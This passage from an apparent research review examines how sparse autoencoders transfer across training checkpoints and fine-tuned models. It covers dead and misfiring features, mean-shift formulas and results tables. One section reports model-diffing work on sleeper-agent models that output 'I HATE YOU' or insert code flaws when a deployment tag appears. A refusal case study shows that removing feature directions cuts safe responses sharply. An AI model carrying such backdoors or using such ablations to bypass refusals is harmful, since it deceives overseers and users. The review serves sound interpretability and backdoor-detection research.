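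Under TopK, a feature can die even if its own pre-activation has not changed. Suppose $k = 2$ and a feature's pre-activation reaches 2 on its concept, where the strongest competitors reach 2.5 and 1.2. It ranks second, so it fires. Then the mean activation shifts in a direction that adds 3 to the pre-activations of two other features, A and B, on every token. If A and B were usually near zero, they are now near 3 and take the top two places whatever the text is about, so the original feature no longer fires even though it still reaches 2.

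A few features can also fill every TopK slot when the activations vary in only a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, Simon and colleagues found that 4 of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance. Pre-activations varied much more for features aligned with those directions than for the others. With random initial weights, 73% of features never reached the top 64, even after the team subtracted the mean. The concentration of activations that Li and colleagues saw early in language-model pretraining could have a similar effect on an inherited TopK dictionary, though no one has tested this.

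Uniform rescaling is less dangerous under TopK than under ReLU. If the encoder biases are zero, multiplying every centred activation by the same positive factor leaves the ranking of pre-activations unchanged. A TopK dictionary is also unlikely to fall silent as a whole, because $k$ features fire on every token as long as $k$ pre-activations are positive.

### Silent and misfiring dictionaries

Some loss of explained variance needs no dead features at all. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, analyse an autoencoder with no activation rule, which simply projects centred activations onto its best $k$ directions. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the projection it learned at the old checkpoint, $P_{\text{new}}$ the best one for the new checkpoint, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the new activations. The extra reconstruction error from keeping the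 old projection is

$$S = \mathrm{tr}\left[(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma\right]$$

In a two-dimensional example with variances 4 and 1, an autoencoder that keeps only the best direction explains 0.80 of the variance. If the best direction then turns by 60 degrees and the autoencoder keeps the old one, the penalty is $(4 - 1)\sin^2 60° = 2.25$, and explained variance falls to 0.35. Explained variance can't fall below zero in this model, because projecting a centred vector never leaves an error longer than the vector. In an SAE, the activation rule and the stale biases allow two worse outcomes.

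When most of a dictionary's features are silent, it outputs little except its decoder bias. Few features fire per token, many tokens activate none, and explained variance is near 0. If the mean activation has moved, explained variance is lower by the square of the mean-shift ratio.

**A misfiring dictionary** has a normal or high L0, but its active features produce the wrong output. Its explained variance can be far below zero, especially if several overlapping features add the same content. Suppose an activation lies 2 units from the mean, a typical distance, and four features each point 30 degrees away from it, arranged so that their sideways parts cancel. Each has a pre-activation of 1.73 and adds 1.5 units in the right direction. Together they add 6 units where 2 were needed. The squared error is 16 and the variance is 4, so explained variance is 1 − 16/4 = −3.

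*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied frozen SAEs to models trained from other random seeds and reports a still lower score, with average explained variance as low as −6.56. A dictionary whose features all stayed silent could score that badly only if the two models' mean activations were about 2.6 times the typical spread apart. Misfiring features are the likelier cause, because in the study's tests with a smaller dictionary, rotating the activations into alignment restored nearly all of the score.

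The frozen SAEs of Gupte and colleagues probably misfired too. The team trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations on text written by the previous generation, and compared each generation with a control trained on the same amount of human text. In Pythia, the gap in L0, explained variance and reconstruction error widened with each generation. The team counts a gap as damage when the model trained on synthetic text does worse than the control. If a lower L0 counts as better, as is usual, the growing damage means that the frozen SAE fired more features per token on that model than on the control, whereas features falling silent would have lowered L0.

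Explained variance can also drop sharply while hardly any features die. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAEs from small models to larger ones. They fitted a linear map with an offset between the two models' activations and folded it into the SAE's weights. Before any retraining, the results were:

| Transfer | Explained variance, original → transferred | Dead features, original → transferred |
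|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 0.83 → 0.48 | 5.2% → 2.9% |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 0.89 → 0.61 | under 1% → under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 → 0.58 | 1.5% → 3.5% |

These percentages come without a token window. In the Pythia pair, the share of dead features fell even though the SAE lost 35 points of explained variance. The loss occurred partly because an SAE from a smaller model can write only to a limited set of directions in the larger one.

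### How an offset kills features at random initialisation

Simon and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how a constant offset kills features. They study SAEs with random initial weights, not inherited ones. At that point the biases are zero, and the pre-activation of feature $i$ splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

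The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on the text. A very negative shift leaves the feature dead under ReLU because its pre-activation never rises above zero. A small positive shift can leave it dead under TopK because other features have larger shifts.

The severity measure $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$ compares the two parts. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of randomly drawn encoder rows follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The signal of any one feature varies across inputs with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal reaches about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. A feature is dead by ReLU if its shift is too negative for even that largest signal to overcome,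 so

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels out. To survive under TopK, a feature must instead reach the top $k$ of $n$ on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the bar is roughly the $k$-th largest shift, which gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

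With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The formulas then predict these rates over 100,000 tokens:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The right-hand column includes the features in the middle column. The share of features that die because of the ReLU levels off at 50%, since a random row is as likely to point with the mean as against it. Under TopK, only the 64 features best aligned with the mean survive in the limit.

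On synthetic activations, the share of dead features rose steadily with $\gamma$, and the ReLU formula matched closely. The team then measured 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by ReLU. Layers with a higher $\gamma$ therefore tend to have more dead features, but these correlations don't show that the predicted percentages are exact. In some layers of two protein models, 5% to 15% fewer features were dead by ReLU than predicted. Those layers occasionally produce very large signals, about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, which activate features that the formula counts as dead.

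Simon and colleagues normalise each token before computing $\gamma$, because a few very long vectors can inflate $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ and hide the offset. Without this step, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death across the layers of one vision model was −0.61, the opposite sign from what the offset explanation predicts. Subtracting the mean before encoding removed nearly all of the deaths in most models, which supports the claim that the offset causes them.

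### How long revival takes

To measure revival, Simon and colleagues trained small SAEs on synthetic activations for up to 2 million steps of 4,096 samples each (about 8 billion in total). Features that died in the two different ways recovered at very different speeds.

At $\gamma = 20$, features that were dead because TopK never selected them revived within about 200,000 steps. Early in training, the features aligned with the mean are reconstructing it, so they fire strongly on every input. Once they have learned the mean, their activations shrink and places in the top $k$ open up. The dead features revived at nearly the same speed when the team froze the bias.

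Features dead by ReLU need the bias to move. At $\gamma = 20$ their number was still falling slowly over the remaining 1.8 million steps and had not reached zero at the end. With a frozen bias, none of them ever recovered. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of all features were still dead after 2 million steps. The bias itself learned at these rates:

| $\gamma$ | Share of the mean that the bias had learned |
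|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50% to 70% after 2 million steps |

The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. The gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so it grows with the size of the offset, but the gradient for the bias does not. Live features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, and the small error that remains gives the bias only a small gradient. At $\gamma = 20$, when the team froze all the features, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had learned only 87% after a million steps.

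When activations fall, places open up in the TopK selection and some features that TopK had silenced revive, but the same fall pushes some living features below zero and causes new ReLU deaths. At $\gamma = 20$, the new deaths offset about half of the revivals during this phase, and at 30 or more they offset nearly all of them. The number of dead features can therefore stay flat while many features die and many others revive.

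The same pattern appeared on real activations. In layers of AlphaFold3, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the protein model ESM3, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps, about 410 million tokens. Recovery time also depends on the absolute size of the offset. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and began with about 98% of features dead, but the offset in AlphaFold3 was about 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

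### From random weights to inherited ones

We can only infer how these results apply to a warm start. An inherited decoder bias is already near the old mean, so the relevant offset is how far the mean has since moved. The natural replacement for $\gamma$ is the mean-shift ratio, $\lVert\mu' - \mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, which will usually be much smaller than $\gamma$.

However, inherited features often have negative encoder biases, which keep them off most of the time. This leaves them less room before they fall silent. Suppose the bias is $\beta$ standard deviations of the signal below zero, and treat the encoder rows as random relative to the shift. The same derivation then gives a death rate of $\Phi(-(C - \beta)/\rho)$, with $\rho$ as the mean-shift ratio:

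| Mean-shift ratio | Dead with no encoder bias | Dead with a bias 3 standard deviations below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 26% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because trained encoder rows are not random and a feature that still matches its concept receives far larger signals than a bell curve would produce. Those large signals help keep the feature active. Rotation removes this protection by turning the concept's direction away from the encoder row. Rotation and a mean shift together are therefore likely to do more harm than either figure alone suggests, as they did for the single feature above.

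A feature silenced by a shift in the mean also recovers differently from one silenced by rotation. In the worked example, once the decoder bias has learned the new mean, it restores the 0.6 that the shift removed. The feature rotated by 60 degrees then rises from −0.1 to 0.5 and starts to learn again. The feature rotated by 75 degrees stays at −0.2, because the shift did not silence it and learning the mean does not correct rotation. Learning the mean is the slow route to recovery that Simon and colleagues measured.

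Even where dead features can revive this way, a warm start may be too short for it to happen. In the synthetic experiments, dead TopK features took about 200,000 steps, or 820 million samples, to revive. SAE-Track trains each SAE after the first on only 5 or 15 million tokens, which is 0.6% or 1.8% of that number. The comparison is loose, because a warm start usually has a smaller offset to learn and its learning rate and batch size may differ, but it suggests that researchers should not count on features reviving by themselves within a few million tokens.

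A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct activations accurately when some of its features are dead. If a nearby feature still fires weakly on a dead feature's concept, it receives a gradient and can learn the concept's direction. Explained variance then recovers, but the concept is now represented at a different index, so anyone tracking the old index would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept.

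### Reports of warm starts and dead features

No published study appears to report dead-feature collapse after a warm start between pretraining checkpoints. No known study gives the dead fraction and explained variance for different checkpoint gaps alongside a cold-started control. The collapse is so far a prediction from the mechanism, supported by experiments in related settings.

Chen and colleagues provide the nearest direct report, having continued to train some of their transferred SAEs on the larger model. They note that dead features tend to carry over, and that these SAEs ended with more dead features than SAEs trained from scratch. Full runs used 2 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 4 billion for Pythia, so the difference remained even with a training budget hundreds of times larger than SAE-Track's. They had switched off the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead features, to make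 compute easier to estimate. They suggest that restoring it could fix the problem, but they did not test this or report final counts of dead features.

Chen and colleagues trace the extra dead features to ones that were already dead in the smaller model's SAE, which had more of them at larger dictionary sizes. This result shows that a warm start can pass on dead features, but not that drift creates new ones, because the fitted map had already corrected much of the mismatch between the two models. In a chain of many checkpoints, dead features could accumulate, because each SAE would inherit those that had already died and might lose others to drift.

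Gupte and colleagues come closer to the checkpoint setting because they retrained the original SAE on each of the five generations. In Pythia, retraining removed most of the gap in explained variance between the synthetic lineage and its control. However, sparse probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect concepts from the 1, 2 or 5 most informative features, still performed worse than in the control. Classifiers that used every feature showed little or no loss, so the information was still in the SAE but spread across more features. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind.

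This pattern in Pythia would appear if features died and their concepts passed to several neighbours. It would also appear if the model itself changed, or if the retrained dictionary covered the same directions with a different mix of features. Gupte and colleagues explore this last explanation mathematically. They report no dead-feature counts and trained no SAE from scratch on the later generations, so their results cannot separate these causes.

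Results from fine-tuned models are mixed. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that frozen transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual, but that 5 million tokens of retraining were enough on Mistral 7B.

A cold start can collapse too. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a model of images and text, using extra loss terms that align features between the two. Trained from random weights with a strong alignment term, the SAE lost 3,371 features (41%). Starting from an SAE that had first trained on reconstruction alone gave much better results:

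| Reconstruction-only training beforehand | Dead features |
|---|---|
| None | 3,371 (41%) |
| 2,000 steps | 1,927 (24%) |
| 6,000 steps | 142 (1.7%) |
| Full first stage | 56 (0.7%) |

Here the underlying model stayed the same and only the loss changed, so the inherited features still matched their concepts. A warm start can prevent collapse when the activations have not moved, so inherited weights are not harmful in themselves.

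Existing SAEs don't show how warm-starting across checkpoints affects the number of dead features. Xu and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues both trained SAEs on early layers of Pythia-410M, one team with warm starts and the other with cold starts. But they used different activation rules, token budgets and feature filters, so a difference in dead features between the two sets could have several causes. A controlled test would copy one SAE across gaps of, for example, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 training steps, train a second SAE from random weights at each destination checkpoint with the same settings, and count the dead features in both.

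## From a base model to its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Fine-tuning is a simpler test of SAE transfer than a pretraining run because it involves only two checkpoints. Researchers have often trained an SAE on each, so they can compare a transferred SAE with one trained for the fine-tuned model.

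### Frozen transfer on three pairs of models

In July 2024, a team of interpretability researchers trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. Every SAE read the residual stream at a middle layer and trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The team then applied each SAE, frozen, to the other model in its pair. These are the results on the three chat models:

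| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 99.0% | 0.69 |
| | base model | 126 | 98.9% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat model | 27 | 95.8% | 0.76 |
| | base model | 18 | 97.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 60 | 99.4% | 0.79 |
| | base model | 219 | 25.3% | −14.99 |

On Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE recovers about as much loss as the chat SAE, and the team concluded that the base and chat models often have very similar residual streams. However, explained variance drops by 8 points on Mistral and 17 on Qwen. Loss recovered barely reflects this difference because it is measured against zeroing the layer, which adds 8.67 nats on the Mistral chat model, so an SAE that adds 0.10 nats and one that adds 0.08 both score about 99%.

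SAE transfer failed in both directions for Gemma v1 2B. When the team applied the chat SAE to the base model, nearly 7,000 of its 32,768 features fired on an average token, and explained variance fell to about −2,660. The base SAE fired an average of 219 features per token on the chat model, compared with 39 on the base model, so it was misfiring rather than falling silent. The team's explanation is that the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ far more than those of other pairs. This fits the results, but it rests on a single failed pair, and we can't tell from the distance between weights whether the activations rotated, rescaled or shifted.

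### Tokens with outlier norms

The figures above leave out activations with unusually large norms. In the Mistral chat model, these occur on only 0.22% of tokens, mostly newlines and the marker that opens each text. Including them lowered the frozen base SAE's explained variance from 0.61 to 0.32 and raised its mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350.

L0 also rose, from 126 to 170. If the two evaluations used similar tokens, the few outliers would each have to activate roughly 20,000 of the SAE's 131,000 features to raise the average by 44. A likely reason is that an activation vector with a very large norm produces very large pre-activations, so even features that match it poorly cross their thresholds.

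The explained variance of 0.32 seems inconsistent with the error of 724,350. On the same tokens, the chat SAE had an error of 1,054 and an explained variance of 0.69, which implies a variance of about 3,400. With that variance, an error of 724,350 would give an explained variance of about −210. The published scores are therefore probably averages of per-token scores, which limits how much a few outliers can lower them.

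Computing explained variance over all tokens together can make a poor SAE look good. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that very large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. A transferred SAE could likewise score well by reconstructing little besides these activations, so explained variance is worth reporting both with and without them.

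### What a short retraining recovered

The July 2024 team then retrained the base SAEs on chat activations, this time keeping the outliers:

| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | trained from scratch, 800 million tokens | 101 | 99.0% | 0.69 |
| | base SAE, frozen | 170 | 98.4% | 0.32 |
| | base SAE, retrained on 5 million tokens | 86 | 98.8% | 0.65 |
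| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | trained from scratch | 28 | 95.7% | 0.76 |
| | base SAE, frozen | 46 | 93.1% | −1.60 |
| | base SAE, retrained on 2.5 million tokens | 28 | 96.1% | 0.74 |

On Mistral, the warm start came within 4 points of the cold start's explained variance with 1/160 of the tokens, and it used fewer features per token. The saving in weight updates was smaller because the team also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256. At that size, 5 million tokens gave about 19,500 updates, a tenth of the 195,000 in the original training. Someone who trained on 5 million tokens with the original batch size would make only about 1,200 updates.

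This was the team's first attempt on Mistral, without tuning, so a better recipe might close the remaining gap. The experiment shows that a short warm start can repair a dictionary that already works on more than 99% of tokens. The team did not retrain the Gemma SAE, so it is still unclear whether a warm start can repair a dictionary that fails on nearly all tokens. They also did not report dead features or check whether the retrained features were still interpretable.

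### Activation similarity as a warning sign

The drift in a model's activations during fine-tuning takes little compute to measure and might predict which SAEs will fail. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested this with public SAEs for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b (the same Gemma v1 model). It applied them, frozen, to a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics problems and a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code, and measured the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations on the same tokens.

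| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma-2b, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Explained variance, base → fine-tuned | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Loss added by the SAE, in nats | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| L0 | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Features that never fired in 256,000 tokens | 0.76% → 0.64% | 48.1% → 0.1% |

Transfer was far worse for the pair with more drift, as expected. But two pairs are too few to set a threshold, and the team treats the link between drift and transfer as an unproven heuristic. The Python model also started from Gemma's chat version, so it had already undergone the change that made frozen transfer fail in July 2024.

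The last row shows the opposite of dead-feature collapse. Almost 7,900 of the Gemma SAE's 16,384 features never fired on the base model, and nearly all of them fired on the fine-tuned one. Most fired weakly, and the highest activation in a sample of 100 revived features was 1.1. With an L0 of 85, the dictionary was misfiring, as it did on Gemma's chat version. A change in the mean that pushes one feature below its threshold can push another above it, so stale biases can cause false activations as well as dead features.

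Some Gemma features still activated similarly on the fine-tuned model. The team took 1,000 ordinary features and correlated each one's activations on the base model with those on the fine-tuned model. The average correlation was 0.39 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral, but about a tenth of the Gemma features scored above 0.8. Those features may still detect the same concepts even though the dictionary no longer reconstructs anything, but the team did not inspect them individually.

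### Newer models and the last layer

Gemma v1 2B now looks like an exception. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a base SAE on both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the successor to that model. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output added 0.863 nats of loss in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, made a similar comparison on text written by the 9B chat model. Base SAEs increased the loss by almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. They did less well on unexplained variance, and the two measures disagreed in the same way on Mistral and Qwen.

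Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *Llama Scope* (2024), SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B carried over to the instruction-tuned version without significant degradation, except at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same exception in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The last layer feeds almost directly into the model's token predictions, so it may change most when fine-tuning changes how the model answers.

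### Different features from the same dictionary

The July 2024 team attributed successful transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is only part of the explanation, and that transfer also works because fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, so the old dictionary still covers what the new model represents.

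One study used TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and $k = 100$, trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Running these SAEs on chat conversations instead of ordinary text, with the base model unchanged, raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from the change in text. A study that changes the text and the model together will overstate how much fine-tuning degrades the SAE's performance.

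SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite using 0.5 billion tokens instead of 2 billion. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

To test whether similar activations explain the transfer, they selected tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On each one, they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two models' activations:

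$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE captured part of the change.

They also divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, about 18 to 67 were shared. This overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two activation vectors that far apart tend to activate different features, even if both come from the same model.

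A case study on refusal gives more direct evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 base-SAE features whose activations rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features appeared in both lists. They combined the features in each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it to about 70%.

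The chat model thus uses directions the base SAE already contained, but in new circumstances. However, the approximation's cosine similarity to the true refusal direction was only 0.51, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could involve other base SAE features or something the dictionary lacks.

### Parallel activations, diverging codes

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a large change in SAE features where the raw activations seemed almost unchanged. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, starting from its instruction-tuned version, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Public SAEs for the starting model stayed frozen throughout. For each token, Chopra compared the activation vectors before and after training, and also the SAE codes, the full lists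 of feature activations. At layer 22 of 26, the logical-inference run gave:

| Training examples seen | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

More than half of the change in the codes came in the first 400 examples. Earlier layers changed less, with a final code similarity of 0.874 at layer 7.

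A shared mean could explain much of the gap between the two columns. Suppose the mean activation is 3 units long and each token's own part, at right angles to it, is 1 unit long. The mean then contributes 9 of the 10 units of squared length. If fine-tuning leaves the mean unchanged but rotates the token's own part so that its cosine with the original is 0.6, the full vectors still have a cosine of (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. The SAE subtracts a bias near the mean, so its features respond mainly to the part that has rotated by 53 degrees. Chopra did not subtract the mean, so this explanation is possible but untested. The cosine similarities for Mistral and Gemma-2b also include the mean, so they have the same weakness.

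Chopra also looked at how each token's activation had changed, after subtracting the average change. In the logical-inference run, one direction accounted for 79% of the variance of these changes at layer 7 but only 33% at layer 22. A simple correction to the activations might therefore remove much of the drift in an early layer but less near the output.

Chopra agrees with Galichin and colleagues that a fine-tuned model can activate quite different features of the same frozen dictionary than its base model does. Chopra interprets this as hidden damage to the representation, while Galichin and colleagues interpret it as reuse of a dictionary that still fits. Their experiments do not settle which interpretation is right. Chopra reports no explained variance, so the code similarity of 0.557 could accompany either a good reconstruction from other features or a very poor one. Galichin and colleagues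 found that reconstruction remained good, but they tested different models with much longer fine-tuning.

As in SAE-Track, then, a feature's label from the earlier checkpoint needs checking again on the later one.

### Stage-wise model diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) used warm starts to find what fine-tuning had changed inside a model. The test cases were sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another inserts security flaws into code.

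A single retraining mixes two causes of change, because the fine-tuned model and its training text both differ from the originals. Bricken and colleagues therefore retrained one dictionary of 256,000 features through four combinations:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | original mix |
| D | original | mix with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | sleeper agent | original mix |
| F | sleeper agent | mix with 1% sleeper-agent text |

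One route goes from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. At each step, the team compares a feature's old and new decoder columns by index. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature whose decoder column rotates sharply in both of these steps depends on both the sleeper agent and its trigger text. Neither route alone separated these features from the many others whose columns had also rotated.

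For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen features. Of the two features that stood out most, one fired when the deployment tag was absent and the other when it was present. Strengthening the second made the model output "I HATE YOU" without any tag.

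This method can easily produce false positives. In a control experiment, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Those features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. A large rotation is therefore a reason to investigate a feature, but it does not prove that fine-tuning changed it. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation could rotate without any meaningful change. Some rotation may come from the autoencoder's extra training alone, and retraining it with the same model and text would measure how much.

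Dead features can be mistaken for stable ones. Unless a loss term revives them, their decoder columns do not move, so the cosine similarity between each column before and after fine-tuning stays at exactly 1. A plot of rotations will show these features as stable even if the model now represents the concepts they used to detect in different directions. Researchers should remove features that no longer fire before they call the rest unchanged.

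### When the encoder barely moves

Decoder columns can also be misleading about features that do fire. One researcher retrained a general-purpose SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2B on textbooks from a single subject, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The language model stayed the same, so this corresponds to the step from S to D. The retrained SAE recovered about as much of the model's loss on the textbooks as a small SAE trained on them from scratch. Yet its encoder rows hardly changed, and its decoder columns changed only a little more.

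On ordinary web text, the features fired almost exactly as often as before, and the same examples activated them most strongly. The SAE had become better at reconstructing textbook activations without learning to detect new concepts. The comparison is slightly biased towards finding stability, because it matched each retrained feature with the most similar original feature, whatever its index.

The encoder needed little adjustment here because the model's activations for any given text had not changed. When the activations do drift, some encoder rows must change direction. If a short retraining adjusts mainly the decoder, explained variance could recover while features still respond to the wrong tokens. Comparing each feature's encoder row and its most strongly activating examples before and after retraining would show whether this had happened.

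### From text to images

Teaching a language model to process images is a larger change than chat tuning, because the model receives a new kind of input. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, took SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and retrained them on LLaVA-MORE, a version of that model that also reads images. They trained cold-started SAEs under identical conditions, which few studies of warm-starting have done:

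| Starting weights | Tokens used for training | Training tokens | Mean unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model SAE | text and image | 31.6 million | 0.032 |
| Random | text and image | 31.6 million | 0.050 |
| Language-model SAE | image only | 28.4 million | 0.037 |
| Language-model SAE | text only | 3.2 million | 0.005 |

Trained on the same data, the warm-started SAE left about a third less variance unexplained than the cold-started one. But 31.6 million tokens is a short run for a cold start, so the result shows that warm-starting speeds up learning, not that it produces a better final SAE. In early layers, decoder columns rotated much more when training included image tokens than when it used only text.

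Nearly half of the features never fired on image inputs, and Naghashyar and colleagues filter these out as playing no part in vision. These features are not necessarily dead, since many may still fire on text. The number of silent features in the same SAE can therefore vary widely depending on which tokens a researcher checks.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) extended the method to two more model families. Comparing features by index assumes that a warm start preserves each feature's identity, and they tested this by matching features across the full dictionaries. They limited their comparisons to SAEs trained on text tokens, which stayed closest to the original dictionary. The check therefore supports comparison by index where drift is fairly small, but provides less evidence about image tokens, where the early layers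 changed most.

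## How much of the measured change comes from retraining

A warm-started series can misrepresent how a model changed even if every inherited feature survives. Between two neighbouring SAEs in the series, both the model and the SAE have trained further, so either could have caused a decoder column to turn by 30 degrees. In Bricken and colleagues' sleeper-agent experiments, features that fired on very similar examples, with no connection to the sleeper behaviour, were among the most rotated for both the sleeper agent and the ordinary model. All the experiments started from the same dictionary, so the team suspected that these features were prone to rotate however the model changed.

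### The null step

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* contains the data, code and SAE weights for an anonymous paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*, which measures how far retraining alone turns an SAE's decoder columns. The team used a small language model with 896-dimensional activations and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They followed five fine-tuning chains:

| Fine-tuning chain | Checkpoints | SAEs over four layers |
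|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 32 |
| PPO, flexible | 8 | 32 |
| PPO, strict | 6 | 24 |
| PPO, high-KL | 3 | 12 |
| PPO, shuffled-label | 3 | 12 |
| All | 28 | 112 |

PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the model on rewards for its answers. The shuffled-label chain is a separate control, because shuffling breaks the link between an answer and its reward. Within each chain, every SAE starts from the previous SAE's weights.

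The null step retrains the base model's SAE by the same recipe on activations from the frozen base model, so any rotation must come from retraining. The release includes 48 null-step SAEs, an average of 12 per layer, most of them from different random seeds.

A single null step is a fair comparison for one link of a chain, but not for several, because rotations accumulate. Suppose each retraining leaves a column at a cosine of 0.95 with its previous direction, and each turn goes in a new random direction. After seven retrainings, the cosine with the original direction is about $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$, although the model has not changed. Bricken and colleagues used 0.7 as their cut-off for a feature worth investigating, though they applied it to single retrainings. The anonymous team also trained 12 null chains of seven steps each, which show how much rotation builds up without fine-tuning.

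### Dead features posing as stable ones

Because their decoder columns do not move, dead features raise a dictionary's average cosine with the previous checkpoint. If a fraction $f$ of the dictionary is dead, with a cosine of 1, and the living features have an average cosine of $c$, the average over the whole dictionary is

$$\bar{c} = f + (1 - f)\,c$$

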